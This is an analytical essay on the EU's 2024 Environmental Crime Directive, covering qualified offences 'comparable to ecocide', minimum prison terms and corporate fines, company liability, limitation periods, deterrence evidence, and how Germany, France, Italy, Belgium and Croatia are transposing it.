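Suppose the owner of a pesticide maker with twelve employees has eighty tonnes of toxic waste pumped into a large lagoon at night to save on disposal costs. The owner knows the waste will kill almost everything there, and the lagoon stays nearly lifeless for thirty years.

This is a qualified offence because the discharge is illegal and fits point (a), the owner acted intentionally, and the discharge did lasting damage throughout the lagoon, which is an ecosystem of considerable size. The firm's small size does not affect whether the offence is complete, because the test in Article 3(3) is the damage caused. The owner's conduct also meets the panel's definition, so "comparable to ecocide" is accurate here.

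The label "ecocide" would change little for the owner besides the stigma. Even if the ICC had jurisdiction over ecocide, it would probably leave a case of this size to the national courts. A national prosecutor could charge the owner with the qualified offence, under whatever name it has in the national code, and also seek penalties against the firm.

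## Penalties for people and companies

A company owner who has toxic waste pumped into a lagoon risks prison, and the company risks a fine. The directive sets minimum standards for both penalties.

### Prison terms

Article 5(2) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1203 on the protection of the environment through criminal law* (2024) requires "a maximum term of imprisonment of at least" a set number of years for each group of offences. Kert (2025), in *European Union requirements regarding criminal law and civil and administrative sanctions*, calls these "minimum maximum penalties". National law must allow sentences of at least that length, but the directive prescribes no minimum sentence, so a judge may still be able to impose a few months or suspend the sentence, even for a qualified offence.

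| Offence | Points of Article 3(2) | The national maximum must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional base offence that causes a death | (a) to (d), (f), (j) to (l), (r) | 10 years |
| Qualified offence | Any | 8 years |
| Base offence committed with serious negligence that causes a death | (a) to (d), (f), (j) to (l) | 5 years |
| Other intentional base offences | (a) to (l), (p), (s), (t) | 5 years |
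| Other intentional base offences, mainly against wildlife and habitats | (m) to (o), (q), (r) | 3 years |
| Base offence committed with serious negligence, with no death | All those that cover serious negligence | No figure |

When an offence is qualified, the required maximum prison sentence rises more for some conduct than for others. It rises from five years to eight for pollution under point (a), and from three to eight for degrading a protected habitat under point (q). The heavier charge therefore adds more to the maximum for a developer who bulldozes a protected orchid meadow than for most polluters.

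The last row applies to a manager who left a failing valve in place but trusted it to hold. If the lake died and nobody was killed, Article 5(1) requires only "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" criminal penalties. A manager who accepted that the lake would die could face eight years in prison for the same inaction.

Germany's bill sets a maximum sentence of ten years for the qualified offence, which is more than the Directive requires. According to the Bundestag paper, the government chose ten years because German criminal law has no eight-year maximum.

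### Ecosystems and human deaths

Ricardo Pereira, a lawyer at Cardiff University, objects in *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203* that this scale puts people above nature. The qualified offence is defined only by harm to the environment, yet the longest prison term applies only when a person dies. Pereira argues that offences "comparable to ecocide" should also carry at least ten years, and notes that several former Soviet states punish ecocide with ten to twenty years. He also criticises the three-year figure for most biodiversity offences, some of which are committed by criminal organisations.

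One reply is that the ranking depends on the offender's fault as well as on the victim. Recital 26 suggests that the ten-year figure is meant for offenders who wanted a person's death or accepted that it was likely. Someone who kills through serious negligence falls into a five-year group, below someone who intentionally destroys an ecosystem. The directive therefore ranks an intended or accepted death above an intended or accepted ecological disaster, as most people would if one life and one lake were at stake.

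A state that disagrees can also set the same maximum for both. Germany's ten-year maximum would still leave a difference, because an intentional environmental crime that causes a death would carry at least three years and at most fifteen, the limit that applies when a German statute names no maximum.

Harm to people is a better argument for Pereira's proposal than the equal worth of nature. Damage on the scale of Article 3(3) usually hurts people as well, by ruining drinking water, fisheries or farmland, but the harm is spread over thousands of them and may never include a death that a prosecutor can prove. Someone who cared only about people could therefore support a ten-year penalty for poisoning a region's groundwater.

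Few offenders are likely to receive the maximum, so the gap between eight and ten years may have little effect on sentences. It has more effect on how long authorities have to bring a case, because the directive ties limitation periods to the maximum sentence.

### When the company is liable

A company or similar body, which the directive calls a "legal person", can become liable under Article 6 in two ways.

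Article 6(1) applies when someone with a leading position in the company commits the offence for its benefit. A leading position means the power to represent the company, to make decisions for it or to exercise control within it. The owner of the pesticide maker holds such a position, and the illegal dumping saved the firm its disposal costs, so the firm is liable along with the owner.

Article 6(2) makes a company liable when a leader's lack of supervision or control allowed a subordinate to commit the offence for the company's benefit. Suppose a foreman at a larger chemical company has waste pumped into the lagoon at night to keep production running, and accepts that the lagoon will die. The director responsible for waste has not checked the disposal records for three years. If proper checks would have stopped the foreman, the company is liable.

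In that case the company is liable for a qualified offence even though none of its directors intended any harm, because the foreman acted intentionally and the director failed to supervise the foreman. This partly makes up for the difficulty of convicting board members.

The directive requires a company to be liable only for offences committed for its benefit. It therefore does not require liability if an employee poisons the lagoon to take revenge on the company, or if a manager secretly accepts a stranger's waste for cash and keeps the money. Saving the company money or time would normally be a benefit, and Article 6 does not require the benefit to be large.

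Under Article 6(3), prosecuting a company does not rule out criminal proceedings against the people, including executives, who committed the offence, incited it or were accessories to it. This matters because shareholders ultimately bear a corporate fine, and the manager who made the decision may have moved to another firm by then.

States, "public bodies exercising State authority" and public international organisations do not count as legal persons under the Directive. An environment agency that wrecked a wetland would therefore fall outside Article 6, although its officials could still face charges personally. A state-owned mining company that sells ore on the open market would probably be covered, since it exercises no State authority in doing so. A town that runs its own sewage works is harder to classify.

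Germany does not recognise corporate crime, so it uses the option of non-criminal penalties. It fines companies under its Act on Regulatory Offences, and the bill keeps that system.

### A share of turnover or a fixed sum

Fines are the only penalty that every state must provide for companies. For most base offences, Article 7(3) requires the maximum fine to be at least 5% of the company's total worldwide turnover or €40 million. For the five offences in the three-year group, the figures are 3% or €24 million.

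The "or" lets each member state choose the method. Petzsche and Bohn explain that EU law permits either one and that the choice is political. Several summaries of the directive wrongly add "whichever is higher", which appears in the EU's data protection regulation.

The two methods give the same maximum fine at a turnover of €800 million, because 5% of €800 million is €40 million. The lower percentage and fixed sum also match at that turnover. In both cases, the percentage allows a higher fine than the fixed sum only when turnover exceeds that amount.

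| Worldwide turnover | Maximum at 5% | Fixed maximum | Fixed maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €5 million | €40 million | 40% |
| €800 million | €40 million | €40 million | 5% |
| €10 billion | €500 million | €40 million | 0.4% |
| €321.9 billion | €16.095 billion | €40 million | 0.01% |

The last row is Petzsche and Bohn's example of a large German carmaker. They conclude that a fixed sum favours big companies, which can also do the most environmental damage, and may treat small and medium-sized firms unfairly. Courts can more easily avoid the unfairness to small firms, because any fine must be proportionate to the company's financial circumstances. A court would be unlikely to fine a firm with twelve employees €40 million, but it cannot exceed the maximum when it fines a carmaker.

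The Commission's 2021 proposal provided only for a percentage of turnover. Pereira thinks the fixed sum probably came in because some states do not base fines on turnover, or because the Council feared that fines would be disproportionately high. That fear had some basis, since a fine of 5% of turnover would take five years' profit from a commodity trader with a 1% profit margin. But 5% would be the maximum, and a court could impose a lower fine to account for the thin margin.

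The wording leaves room for lower fines in three other ways. Article 7(3) refers to the turnover "of the legal person", so if only a small subsidiary is liable, its parent group's sales do not appear to count. A state may use turnover from the year before the offence or the year before the decision to fine, and a disaster can reduce a company's sales in between. Finally, the figures are compulsory only when a leader committed the offence. In the foreman's case, where the company is liable for poor supervision, the fine need only be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

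Germany has chosen the fixed sum. Its bill would raise the maximum from €10 million to €40 million for intentional crimes, and set it at €20 million for negligent ones. The new limits would apply to company fines for crimes in general, not just environmental ones. The bill also lists factors for courts to weigh, including the company's efforts to uncover the offence, repair the damage and prevent further offences. Petzsche and Bohn welcome the list but regard the fixed maximum as a missed opportunity.

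They add that German law partly compensates for the low maximum by letting the authorities take away the profit from an offence. When prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018 over the diesel scandal, only €5 million was the penalty, and the remaining €995 million removed the company's economic gain. But the authorities can take away only what a company gained, and one that ruins a river by neglecting a cheap repair may have saved very little.

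### Harsher penalties for qualified offences

The percentages and sums in Article 7(3) apply to base offences. For a company liable for a qualified offence, Article 7(4) requires "more severe" penalties or measures than for base offences, but does not specify how much more severe. By contrast, the directive gives an exact figure for the manager's prison term.

A state could comply by setting a higher maximum fine, such as €60 million or 8% of turnover. It could also reserve a measure for these cases, such as closing the plant. An increase of a few euros would technically count as "more" but be hard to defend as dissuasive.

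The German government argues that it need not add anything, because public authorities can already refuse contracts to a company after a qualified offence. The notes in the Bundestag paper cite section 124 of the Act against Restraints of Competition, which allows exclusion for proven grave misconduct, among other grounds. In the government's view, the company therefore faces heavier consequences than for an ordinary environmental crime, since it can lose public contracts on top of its fine.

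Hingst, again relying on Sina, replies that authorities can also exclude a company under the same section after an ordinary environmental crime, so exclusion does not make the penalty for the qualified offence more severe. Hingst wants maximum fines based on turnover for the qualified offence, and would have preferred a separate statute on penalties for companies.

Article 7(4) requires a comparison of the penalties a company is exposed to, and under the bill those are the same for both kinds of offence. The government could answer that a catastrophe is more likely than a minor spill to count as grave misconduct, and that courts would set a higher fine for it because the bill requires them to consider the extent and duration of the harm. Both points are fair, but they concern how authorities use their powers in individual cases.

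Exclusion is also a poor measure of severity because its effect depends on the company's customers. It might put a road builder that relies on public contracts out of business but would barely affect a pesticide maker that sells only to farmers. Hingst's reading is better, and one more line in the bill could set a higher maximum for qualified offences.

### Repair, disqualification and closure

Besides prison and fines, the directive lists measures that states may adopt. For people, Article 5(3) includes these:

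- an order to restore the environment within a set period, or to pay compensation if the damage is irreversible or the offender cannot restore it
- disqualification from the type of leading position that the offender used to commit the offence
- loss of permits, public funding and licences
- a temporary ban on running for public office

Article 7(2) has a similar list for companies. A court could place a company under judicial supervision, make it set up a system for checking its compliance with environmental standards, close the establishment involved, or wind the company up.

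The Commission had proposed requiring every state to provide all of these measures. According to Pereira, the Council insisted on making them optional, which weakened the text. Some flexibility was to be expected for companies because national systems differ so much. Pereira thinks the directive could at least have required the additional penalties for people to be criminal.

Restoration addresses the harm most directly, because it makes the polluter pay to repair the damage, while a fine goes to the state. Petzsche and Bohn regret that the German bill does not make restoration a penalty in its own right. Under existing German law, repairing the damage can reduce a sentence, and a court can make it a condition of probation, but courts cannot impose it as a sentence.

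The measures can also conflict. Winding up the pesticide maker would end its pollution, but might leave nobody to pay for thirty years of work on the lagoon. If a company still has money, supervising it and ordering it to restore the damage would often do more for the environment than winding it up. Disqualifying the manager avoids the problem because the company can still pay.

The directive also encourages offenders to limit the damage and to give information to the authorities. Article 9 lists two kinds of mitigating circumstance, and each member state must make at least one of them available.

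An offender may get a lighter sentence for restoring the environment, but not where the EU's Environmental Liability Directive already requires the restoration. That directive obliges many industrial operators to repair serious damage, so the operators behind the largest disasters may get no credit for doing so. They can still get credit under Article 9 of the Environmental Crime Directive if they take steps to contain or repair the damage before a criminal investigation begins. For example, a manager who reports a leak the same night and builds a barrier may receive a lighter sentence than one who waits for the police.

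Alternatively, the offender may give the authorities information that they could not otherwise have obtained and that helps them find evidence or identify other offenders. This could be valuable in cases that depend on what a manager knew. The engineer who followed an order to open a valve may be the only witness to that order. Germany already has a general rule that rewards such witnesses, but it applies only to people accused of offences with a raised minimum sentence, which excludes many ordinary environmental crimes. Petzsche and Bohn would prefer a special rule for environmental crime. The German government believes that Article 9 requires no change to German law.

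### Limitation periods and slow damage

A limitation period is the time after which the authorities can no longer prosecute an offence. Article 11(2) sets minimum periods based on the maximum sentence for the offence. The minimum period is ten years if the maximum sentence is at least ten years, five years if it is at least five, and three years if it is at least three.

A qualified offence with an eight-year maximum sentence falls into the five-year group for limitation periods. The period runs from "the commission" of the offence, a term the directive does not define. The definition may decide a case about buried waste, which can go undiscovered for years, but it hardly matters for a sudden spill, which people notice right away.

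Suppose a company illegally buries drums of solvent in 2027. The drums rust through, and by 2031 the solvent has contaminated the groundwater under an entire valley. The water authority discovers the contamination in 2034. If the five-year limit for prosecution runs from the burial, it expired in 2032, two years before the discovery, but if it runs from the damage, the prosecutor has until 2036.

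There is a good argument for counting the limitation period from the damage. A qualified offence is not complete until the damage occurs, and Article 11(1) requires a period long enough for the authorities to tackle these offences effectively. But the directive does not forbid states from counting from the act, and a defendant could object if a court stretched an unclear national rule. Legislators can avoid the dispute by stating that time starts when the damage occurs, or when somebody discovers it.

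German law already deals with the problem fairly well. Under section 78a of the criminal code, the limitation period runs from the result if a result that forms part of the offence occurs after the act. The bill's ten-year maximum sentence also means a ten-year limitation period, so a German prosecutor in this example would have until 2041.

Pereira's proposal of a ten-year maximum sentence would therefore also have allowed more time to prosecute, but the benefit would have been limited. Article 11(4) lets states shorten the ten-year limitation period to as little as five years if certain acts, which might include the start of an investigation, can interrupt or suspend it. Interruption or suspension helps when the authorities suspect an offence in time, but not when the solvent is still underground and nobody is looking for it.

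### Do these penalties deter?

The usual starting point is Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, which Pereira cites. In this model, an offender who thinks only about money compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a company has a one in twenty chance of being fined for illegal dumping. A fine of €40 million has an expected cost of €2 million, so dumping pays if it saves more than that. With a maximum fine of €500 million, dumping would have to save more than €25 million. Doubling the chance of a fine would raise the expected cost as much as doubling the fine.

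Research on companies suggests that the chance of punishment strongly affects whether they comply. In a 2005 study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The study is good evidence that fines can deter routine pollution where a regulator visibly imposes them, but it does not show that a higher maximum fine would deter more.

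Broader reviews are less encouraging. A 2016 meta-analysis of research on corporate crime, by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, found that laws and punishment had mixed results on their own, and that effects were most consistent when the authorities combined several measures. In a 2004 article that Pereira also cites, the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley doubt that changes to criminal law deter many people, because potential offenders rarely know the rules. This applies less to large companies, which employ lawyers to advise them on the law.

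Petzsche and Bohn write that criminologists find little or no effect from fines and imprisonment, and use this as an argument for restoration orders. The only source they cite, an article by Bohn about prison sentences, does not fully support this claim. The American fines show that the claim does not hold for every kind of offender.

There is less evidence about personal liability. In theory, it deters because a company can treat a fine as a business cost, but nobody can serve a manager's prison sentence for them. This argument is strongest for small firms. Once a fine exceeds everything the pesticide maker owns, increasing it adds no deterrence, but the owner still has reason to fear prison or disqualification. In a 1996 study, the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students scenarios about corporate crimes, including a breach of emission standards. Threats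 of punishment influenced students who had few moral objections to the act but made little difference to those who already thought it wrong. The result is plausible, but students' answers about an imagined company are weak evidence of how a plant manager behaves under pressure.

Official statistics do not settle whether environmental crime is rising. Germany's federal bar, the Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer, complains in its *Stellungnahme Nr. 41 zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026) that the directive gives no empirical evidence for its claims that such crime is rising and that the old rules failed. Environmental offences in German police statistics fell from 19,755 in 2019 to 9,709 in 2025, which the bar sees as a sharp contrast with the EU's account of a growing threat. Petzsche and Bohn take the low numbers as a sign of poor enforcement, because they find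 it implausible that a form of crime worth at least $110 billion a year worldwide barely exists in Germany.

The police usually learn of illegal dumping only if somebody looks for it, so a fall in recorded cases may mean less crime or fewer inspections. The federal bar is right that the legislators should have offered better evidence, but the fall does not show that the existing penalties were working.

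None of the research described here tests whether raising a maximum sentence from five years to eight prevents ecological disasters, which are too rare to study this way. The longer sentence can still be justified as a fair response to greater harm. Its deterrent effect will depend heavily on whether managers expect anyone to investigate.

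## What member states have enacted and how they enforce it

Very few member states had fully transposed the directive by the deadline of 21 May 2026. The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* (2026) names 23 that had not reported complete national laws on environmental crime. The Commission opened an infringement procedure, its formal process for making a state comply with EU law, against each of them. Green Savers' *Bruxelas processa Lisboa e outras 22 capitais* (2026), a Portuguese news report, covered the announcement on 15 July.

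The directive binds 25 states, so only Bulgaria and Italy did not receive a letter in July. The letters concern notification, and a state that has told the Commission its transposition is complete does not receive one, even if its law has gaps. The Commission examines the content later and can open a separate case over a faulty law.

Bulgaria's clean record on notification may mean little in practice. Selling certain commodities in breach of the EU's deforestation rules is a base offence under point (p). According to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), the Commission opened a case against Bulgaria on 19 November because it had not appointed an authority to check rubber, though it had done so for every other commodity under those rules. Bulgarian prosecutors are unlikely to hear about illegal rubber if no authority checks rubber importers.

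### What the letters can achieve

Lateness on this scale is bad but not unusual. The July announcement covered fifteen directives, and the Commission wrote to all 27 member states about the energy performance of buildings. Estonia's annex to the package, *JUL2026-NON-COM CYCLE* (2026), lists five overdue directives, including the one on environmental crime. Governments that miss several deadlines at once are probably short of drafting time, so their delay is weak evidence of how they view ecocide.

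Each state had two months, until mid-September, to reply and complete its transposition. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a reasoned opinion, a formal statement of the breach, and then take the state to the Court of Justice. The Commission does not appear to have sent any on this directive by early December.

Promise Institute Europe's *EU Environmental Crime Directive Deadline* (2026) explains that the Court can impose financial penalties based on how serious a breach is and how long it lasts. In March 2025, for example, the Court ordered Germany to pay €34 million for transposing the EU's whistleblower directive late. That is a small sum for the German budget, and the order came more than three years after the directive's main deadline in December 2021.

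Germany has been even slower with criminal law. Petzsche and Bohn write that it transposed the 2011 directive on human trafficking more than three years late, and the 2017 directive on terrorism only in early 2026. The deadline for the terrorism directive was September 2018. The threat of a penalty evidently did little to speed up the legislature in either case.

Late transposition matters more in criminal law than in most fields because a prosecutor cannot rely directly on an overdue directive against a polluter, although a citizen can sometimes rely on one against the state. A law passed later also cannot apply to what the polluter did in the meantime.

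### Four national offences

Some states had an offence for environmental catastrophe before the directive. The table compares three of these offences with the one in Germany's bill.

| State | Status | Damage required | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | In force since 2015 | An irreversible change to an ecosystem's balance, a change that only exceptional and very costly measures can reverse, or a serious threat to public safety | 15 years |
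| France | In force since 2021, for pollution and waste | Serious harm likely to last at least seven years | 10 years |
| Belgium | In force since 1 September 2026, for federal matters | Severe, widespread and long-term damage | 20 years |
| Germany | Government bill | Close to Article 3(3), but the ecosystem must be of at least medium size | 10 years |

All four maximum prison terms exceed the eight years that the directive requires. Any shortfalls concern which conduct the offence covers, what the offender must have known, and how much a company can be fined.

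### Italy's environmental disaster offence

According to Promise Institute Europe, Italy included the directive in its European Delegation Law, through which parliament authorises the government to transpose EU rules by decree. The government could build on article 452-quater of the criminal code, which already punished anyone who unlawfully causes an "environmental disaster" with five to fifteen years in prison.

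Italy's parliament created that crime in 2015, a few months after the country's highest criminal court threw out a conviction in the case of the asbestos maker Eternit because the limitation period had expired. The same law doubled the limitation periods for the new environmental crimes. It therefore addressed damage that emerges slowly nine years before the EU directive set much shorter minimum periods.

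The Italian offence is wider than Article 3(3) in two ways. It covers an irreversible change to an ecosystem's balance even if the damage is not widespread. It also covers reversible damage if repairing it is especially costly and takes exceptional measures. The red mud at Ajka might have met the second test because of the scale of the clean-up.

"Unlawfully" is also a broad term in the Italian code. Italian courts apply it to breaches of laws, regulations and permit conditions, so prosecutors do not have to fit the conduct into a list of twenty points.

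Italian law may fall short of the directive on protected habitats. A developer who bulldozed a small orchid meadow would meet the directive's threshold, but an Italian court could apply Article 452-quater only if the loss had irreversibly changed the balance of an ecosystem or met one of the article's other two tests.

The larger gap was in corporate fines. When the EU adopted the directive in 2024, the maximum Italian fine for a company liable for an environmental disaster was about €1.2 million, far below the €40 million that the directive sets even for most base offences. Articles 3 and 7 were therefore likely to change mainly corporate fines in a state like Italy, which already had a catastrophe offence with long prison terms.

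### France's ecocide offence

Of the states bound by the directive, France was the first to use the word "ecocide" in a statute. The Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021 added it to the Environmental Code, in Article L231-3. Ecocide carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of €4.5 million, which can rise to ten times the profit from the offence.

Promise Institute Europe nevertheless describes Belgium as the first member state to criminalise ecocide, and France's version as being "at a lower level". This is because French law classes offences by gravity, and ecocide is a *délit*, the middle class, which includes theft and fraud, rather than a *crime*, the class that includes murder. A citizens' assembly on climate had asked for a more ambitious offence, and many of its supporters saw the 2021 version as a dilution.

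Like the EU's qualified offence, French ecocide is an aggravated form of other offences, including polluting air or water in deliberate breach of a particular duty of care or safety, and dumping or managing waste illegally. These offences become ecocide if the offender acted intentionally and the harm to health, wildlife, air, soil or water is serious and lasting.

French law defines harm as "lasting" if it is likely to continue for at least seven years, whereas the directive does not specify a duration. The seven-year threshold is arbitrary, but defendants can read it in the statute. A French prosecutor dealing with a poisoned lake knows how long experts must predict the harm will last, while a German prosecutor may have to argue over whether the threshold is several years or several decades.

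France also starts the limitation period when somebody discovers the damage. In the earlier example of the buried solvent drums, a French prosecutor would have until 2040, six years after the discovery in 2034.

The Commission's announcement does not say why France was among the 23, but a comparison of the texts suggests several reasons. The directive's list of base offences is far longer than the French pair of pollution and waste. A developer who bulldozes a protected meadow neither emits nor dumps anything, so the ecocide article does not apply. The same is true of someone who drains a wetland by pumping out too much water, or who releases an invasive species that ruins a river. Other French offences cover some of this conduct, but to meet the directive they would need a version for catastrophic damage with a maximum prison sentence of at least eight years.

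The second difficulty is that French law generally does not count conditional intent as intention, so the manager who left a failing valve in place, accepting that the lake would probably die, might not be guilty of ecocide. The third is that the maximum fine for companies, five times that for individuals, is €22.5 million, well below €40 million. The alternative, a fine of ten times the profit, may exceed €40 million after a lucrative fraud, but not where the company saved only the price of a new valve.

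### Belgium's twenty-year maximum

Belgium has the heaviest penalty and probably the narrowest scope. Its parliament adopted a new penal code in February 2024, and Stop Ecocide International's *Belgium's ecocide law enters into force* reports that Article 94, on ecocide, took effect with the rest of the code on 1 September 2026. The article covers deliberate, unlawful acts or omissions by people who know their conduct will cause severe, widespread and long-term damage to the environment. The code sets a penalty of fifteen to twenty years.

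The limits on Belgium's ecocide offence come from the country's constitution. The regions, Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels, hold most powers over the environment, and the federal parliament could not simply take them over. The offence in Article 94 therefore requires a breach of federal legislation or of an international instrument that binds the federal authority, unless the act took place outside Belgium. According to Stop Ecocide International, the areas under federal authority include the North Sea, ionising radiation and radioactive waste.

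Whether pollution counts as ecocide under Belgium's Article 94 depends on where it happens and which rules it breaks. If a company destroys marine life by dumping chemicals from a ship into the Belgian part of the North Sea, its managers could face up to twenty years in prison. If a factory near Antwerp destroys the life in a river by discharging the same chemicals under a Flemish permit, its managers have not committed ecocide unless the discharge also breaks a rule that binds the federal state, and the Flemish authorities must look to regional law. Belgium's best-known recent pollution case, over long-lasting "PFAS" chemicals from the 3M plant at Zwijndrecht, concerned a factory like this one.

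Even within the federal field, Article 94 does not match Article 3(3). It always requires the damage to be severe, widespread and long-term, while the directive does not require widespread or long-term damage if an ecosystem of considerable value or a protected habitat has been destroyed. Article 94 also requires the offender to know that the damage will follow. If the courts take that to mean near-certainty, the offence will exclude conditional intent, which the directive probably requires member states to cover.

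Belgium's penalties for companies look weak compared with its prison terms. According to press reports from when the code was new, the maximum fine for a company was €1.6 million. Unless another Belgian law adds to that fine, a company could face a lower fine for ecocide than the directive requires for ordinary water pollution.

Belgium therefore belonged on the July list, and the federal law alone could not have removed it. The regions have to create their own qualified offences, with at least eight years' imprisonment, for rivers, soil, waste and nature reserves. The Brussels region had only a draft on 19 November 2026. Campaigners have won the symbolic part of the reform, but the offences that would matter to most Belgian factories are still to come.

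### Bills in Germany and Croatia

Germany's progress has been slow. The justice ministry published a first draft on 16 October 2025, and the cabinet adopted the bill on 29 April 2026, with sizeable changes according to BRAK, the federal bar. The Bundestag first debated the bill on 11 June, according to *Richtlinie zum strafrechtlichen Schutz der Umwelt* (Hausding, 2026), a report by the Bundestag's own news service. The legal affairs committee heard experts on 6 July.

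That hearing is the last clearly documented step for the main bill. No final vote appears to have taken place by early December, which would leave Germany more than six months late.

Even that vote would not complete the transposition, because a second bill, on deforestation-free products, implements other parts of the directive. Hausding (2026), in *Neuregelung des Rechts über entwaldungsfreie Produkte geplant*, announced a vote on that bill for 12 November. Splitting the work makes sense because German environmental crimes are spread across the criminal code and many specialised statutes, but the Commission will count the transposition as complete only when all the parts are in force.

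The main bill departs from the directive in its treatment of ecosystem size and manifestly unlawful permits, and in its lack of a heavier penalty for companies. The government could still correct all three with short amendments.

Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that the Left and the Greens have called for a separate crime named ecocide. The committee considered the Left's motion for such a crime alongside the bill at the July hearing. A separate crime would make the condemnation clearer, but it would help prosecutors only if its elements were also easier to prove. Campaigners' examples from France and Belgium suggest that a legislature can adopt the word "ecocide" and still leave out most of the conduct.

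After the Commission's letter, Croatia's government announced in August 2026 that it would add a crime of ecocide to the criminal code as Article 214a. Stop Ecocide International reports that the government had approved the amendments and sent them to parliament by 15 September, about when the two months for a reply ran out. The timing suggests that the letter helped, though the government must have begun drafting earlier. Parliament can still change the bill, and Croatian prosecutors have only the existing offences until a law is in force.

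### What the 2008 directive changed

The older directive is the closest thing to a test of whether common definitions lead to more enforcement. States had to transpose it by the end of 2010. The Commission evaluated it in 2019 and 2020 using its standard criteria for EU laws: whether the directive was effective, had benefits that justified its costs, was still relevant, fitted with other EU law, and added anything to what states could do alone.

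Over about ten years under the old directive, the number of environmental crimes successfully investigated and sentenced stayed very low. Sentences were too light to deter, and states did not cooperate systematically across borders. The evaluation found gaps in every member state and at every stage, from the police to the courts: too few staff, too little specialised knowledge, low priority, and weak links between environmental regulators and prosecutors. Sina, also citing the evaluation, describes the old directive's scope as outdated and its penalties as weak.

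Missing data limited the evaluation, as few states could provide complete figures on investigations, prosecutions, convictions and penalties. Their statistics also often counted different things, such as police reports in one country and convicted people in another, so a combined total would have meant little. This made it easier for the evaluation to describe weak enforcement than to measure it.

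The evaluation also could not show whether the 2008 directive did little because common definitions have little effect when enforcement depends on inspectors and money, or because the text was weak and gave no figures for prison terms or fines. Several states already punished much of the conduct on its list, so the directive changed little for them. The evaluation is good evidence that a list of crimes is not enough, but weaker evidence about a directive that also sets penalties and requires states to organise their enforcement.

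The same pattern appears at Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors coordinate, where environmental crime made up only about 1% of cases between 2014 and 2018. In its July announcement, the European Commission called environmental crime the world's fourth-largest organised crime activity and put the annual losses at €80–230 billion. That estimate is rough, since the top of the range is almost three times the bottom. But even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with so few cross-border cases, unless most of the crime goes undetected or is handled by national authorities alone.

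More recently, the conservation group WWF analysed legislation in ten member states between April 2025 and February 2026. Promise Institute Europe reports that WWF found gaps in all ten. This was to be expected, since the work ended three months before the deadline and WWF campaigns for strict transposition. WWF analysed the text of the laws, so its findings cannot show whether closing the gaps would produce more cases.

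### Where a common text helps

Enforcement has several stages, and criminal law mostly affects the last ones. Suppose that inspectors discover one illegal waste dump in ten. The police investigate half of the dumps they hear about, prosecutors bring charges in a third of the investigations, and courts convict in half of the trials. An offender's chance of conviction is then one in 120. A longer maximum sentence directly affects only the one offender in 120 who is convicted, and inspectors never discover 108 of the other 119 dumps.

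A higher maximum penalty does, however, have some indirect effects that are more important than the sentence itself. National laws often allow intrusive methods, such as tapping telephones, only for offences above a certain maximum penalty, so raising the maximum can help the police get evidence of what a manager knew. Article 13 of the directive also requires states to make effective investigative tools available for these offences, including, where appropriate, those they use against organised crime.

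A court may normally refuse to surrender a suspect to another EU state if the conduct is not a crime in the court's own country. The European Arrest Warrant removes this check for 32 categories of offence, including environmental crime, if the maximum sentence in the requesting state is at least three years. The new directive requires a maximum of at least three years for every intentional base offence, so all of them should now qualify.

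If a waste trader ruined a valley in Portugal and then moved to Estonia, and Portuguese law set a two-year maximum sentence, the trader's lawyer could ask the Estonian court to compare the two countries' criminal laws. A difference in their lists of hazardous wastes might then stop the surrender. The lawyer could no longer make that argument once Portugal had raised the maximum to the directive's level. The European Investigation Order, which courts use to obtain evidence from other states, has the same list of offences exempt from this comparison and the same three-year threshold.

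Common definitions also make informal help easier, because prosecutors in two countries can discuss an offence with the same elements. Eurojust has written a guide to the directive for prosecutors. According to the European Judicial Network's *Eurojust Note on Directive (EU) 2024/1203 on the protection of the environment* (2026), the guide concentrates on the provisions that affect cooperation between national authorities. The network has contact points in each country who put prosecutors and judges in touch. The contact points discussed the guide at a meeting in Cyprus on 28 and 29 May 2026, a week after the deadline, when most of the countries represented still lacked a complete law.

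None of this finds the illegal dump in the first place. That takes inspections, informants or a neighbour who notices dead fish.

### Duties to staff, train and count

In response to the 2020 evaluation, the legislators added duties that the 2008 directive lacked, in Articles 17 to 25 of the new directive.

Article 17 requires member states to give the authorities that detect, investigate, prosecute and judge environmental crime enough money, technology and qualified staff. States must also consider whether those authorities need to specialise further. Article 18 requires regular specialised training for judges, prosecutors, police and other officials. Article 19 requires the authorities within a state to coordinate, for example by agreeing when a breach should go to a prosecutor and when an administrative fine is enough. Article 20 extends cooperation to other member states, the Commission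 and EU bodies such as Eurojust and Europol.

These duties address the right problems, but the Commission will find them hard to enforce. It can show from the text of a statute that a parliament has set a maximum sentence of six years instead of eight. But to show that a state has too few environmental investigators, it would need to know how many are sufficient, and the directive gives no figure. A government could claim to comply with Article 17 by describing its current staff as adequate.

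Several member states already have specialised environmental units that others could copy. Spain has had an environmental branch in its Guardia Civil since 1988 and a network of environmental prosecutors since the 2000s. France set up units for environmental cases in regional courts under a law of December 2020. Specialisation helps because pollution cases depend on technical evidence that a general prosecutor may rarely see.

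Article 21 requires each member state to publish a national strategy by 21 May 2027. The strategy must set priorities, divide responsibilities among the authorities, and explain how the state will support specialisation and what resources it will need. Publishing a strategy doesn't guarantee those resources, but it lets parliaments and courts of audit check whether the government provides them, for example by comparing the number of investigators it hires with its published estimate of how many it needs.

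The duty on statistics in Article 22 may prove the most useful. States must record, among other things:

- how many environmental offences they register and how many reach a judgment
- how many cases the courts dismiss, including because the limitation period has expired
- how many people and how many companies they prosecute and convict
- what types and levels of penalty the courts impose

A later evaluation could use these figures to find where enforcement is weakest in a particular country. Many registered offences but few prosecutions would suggest a problem with the prosecutors or the quality of the case files. Few registered offences in a heavily industrial region would suggest a lack of inspections. The number of cases dismissed because time had run out would show whether the limitation periods are too short for slow pollution.

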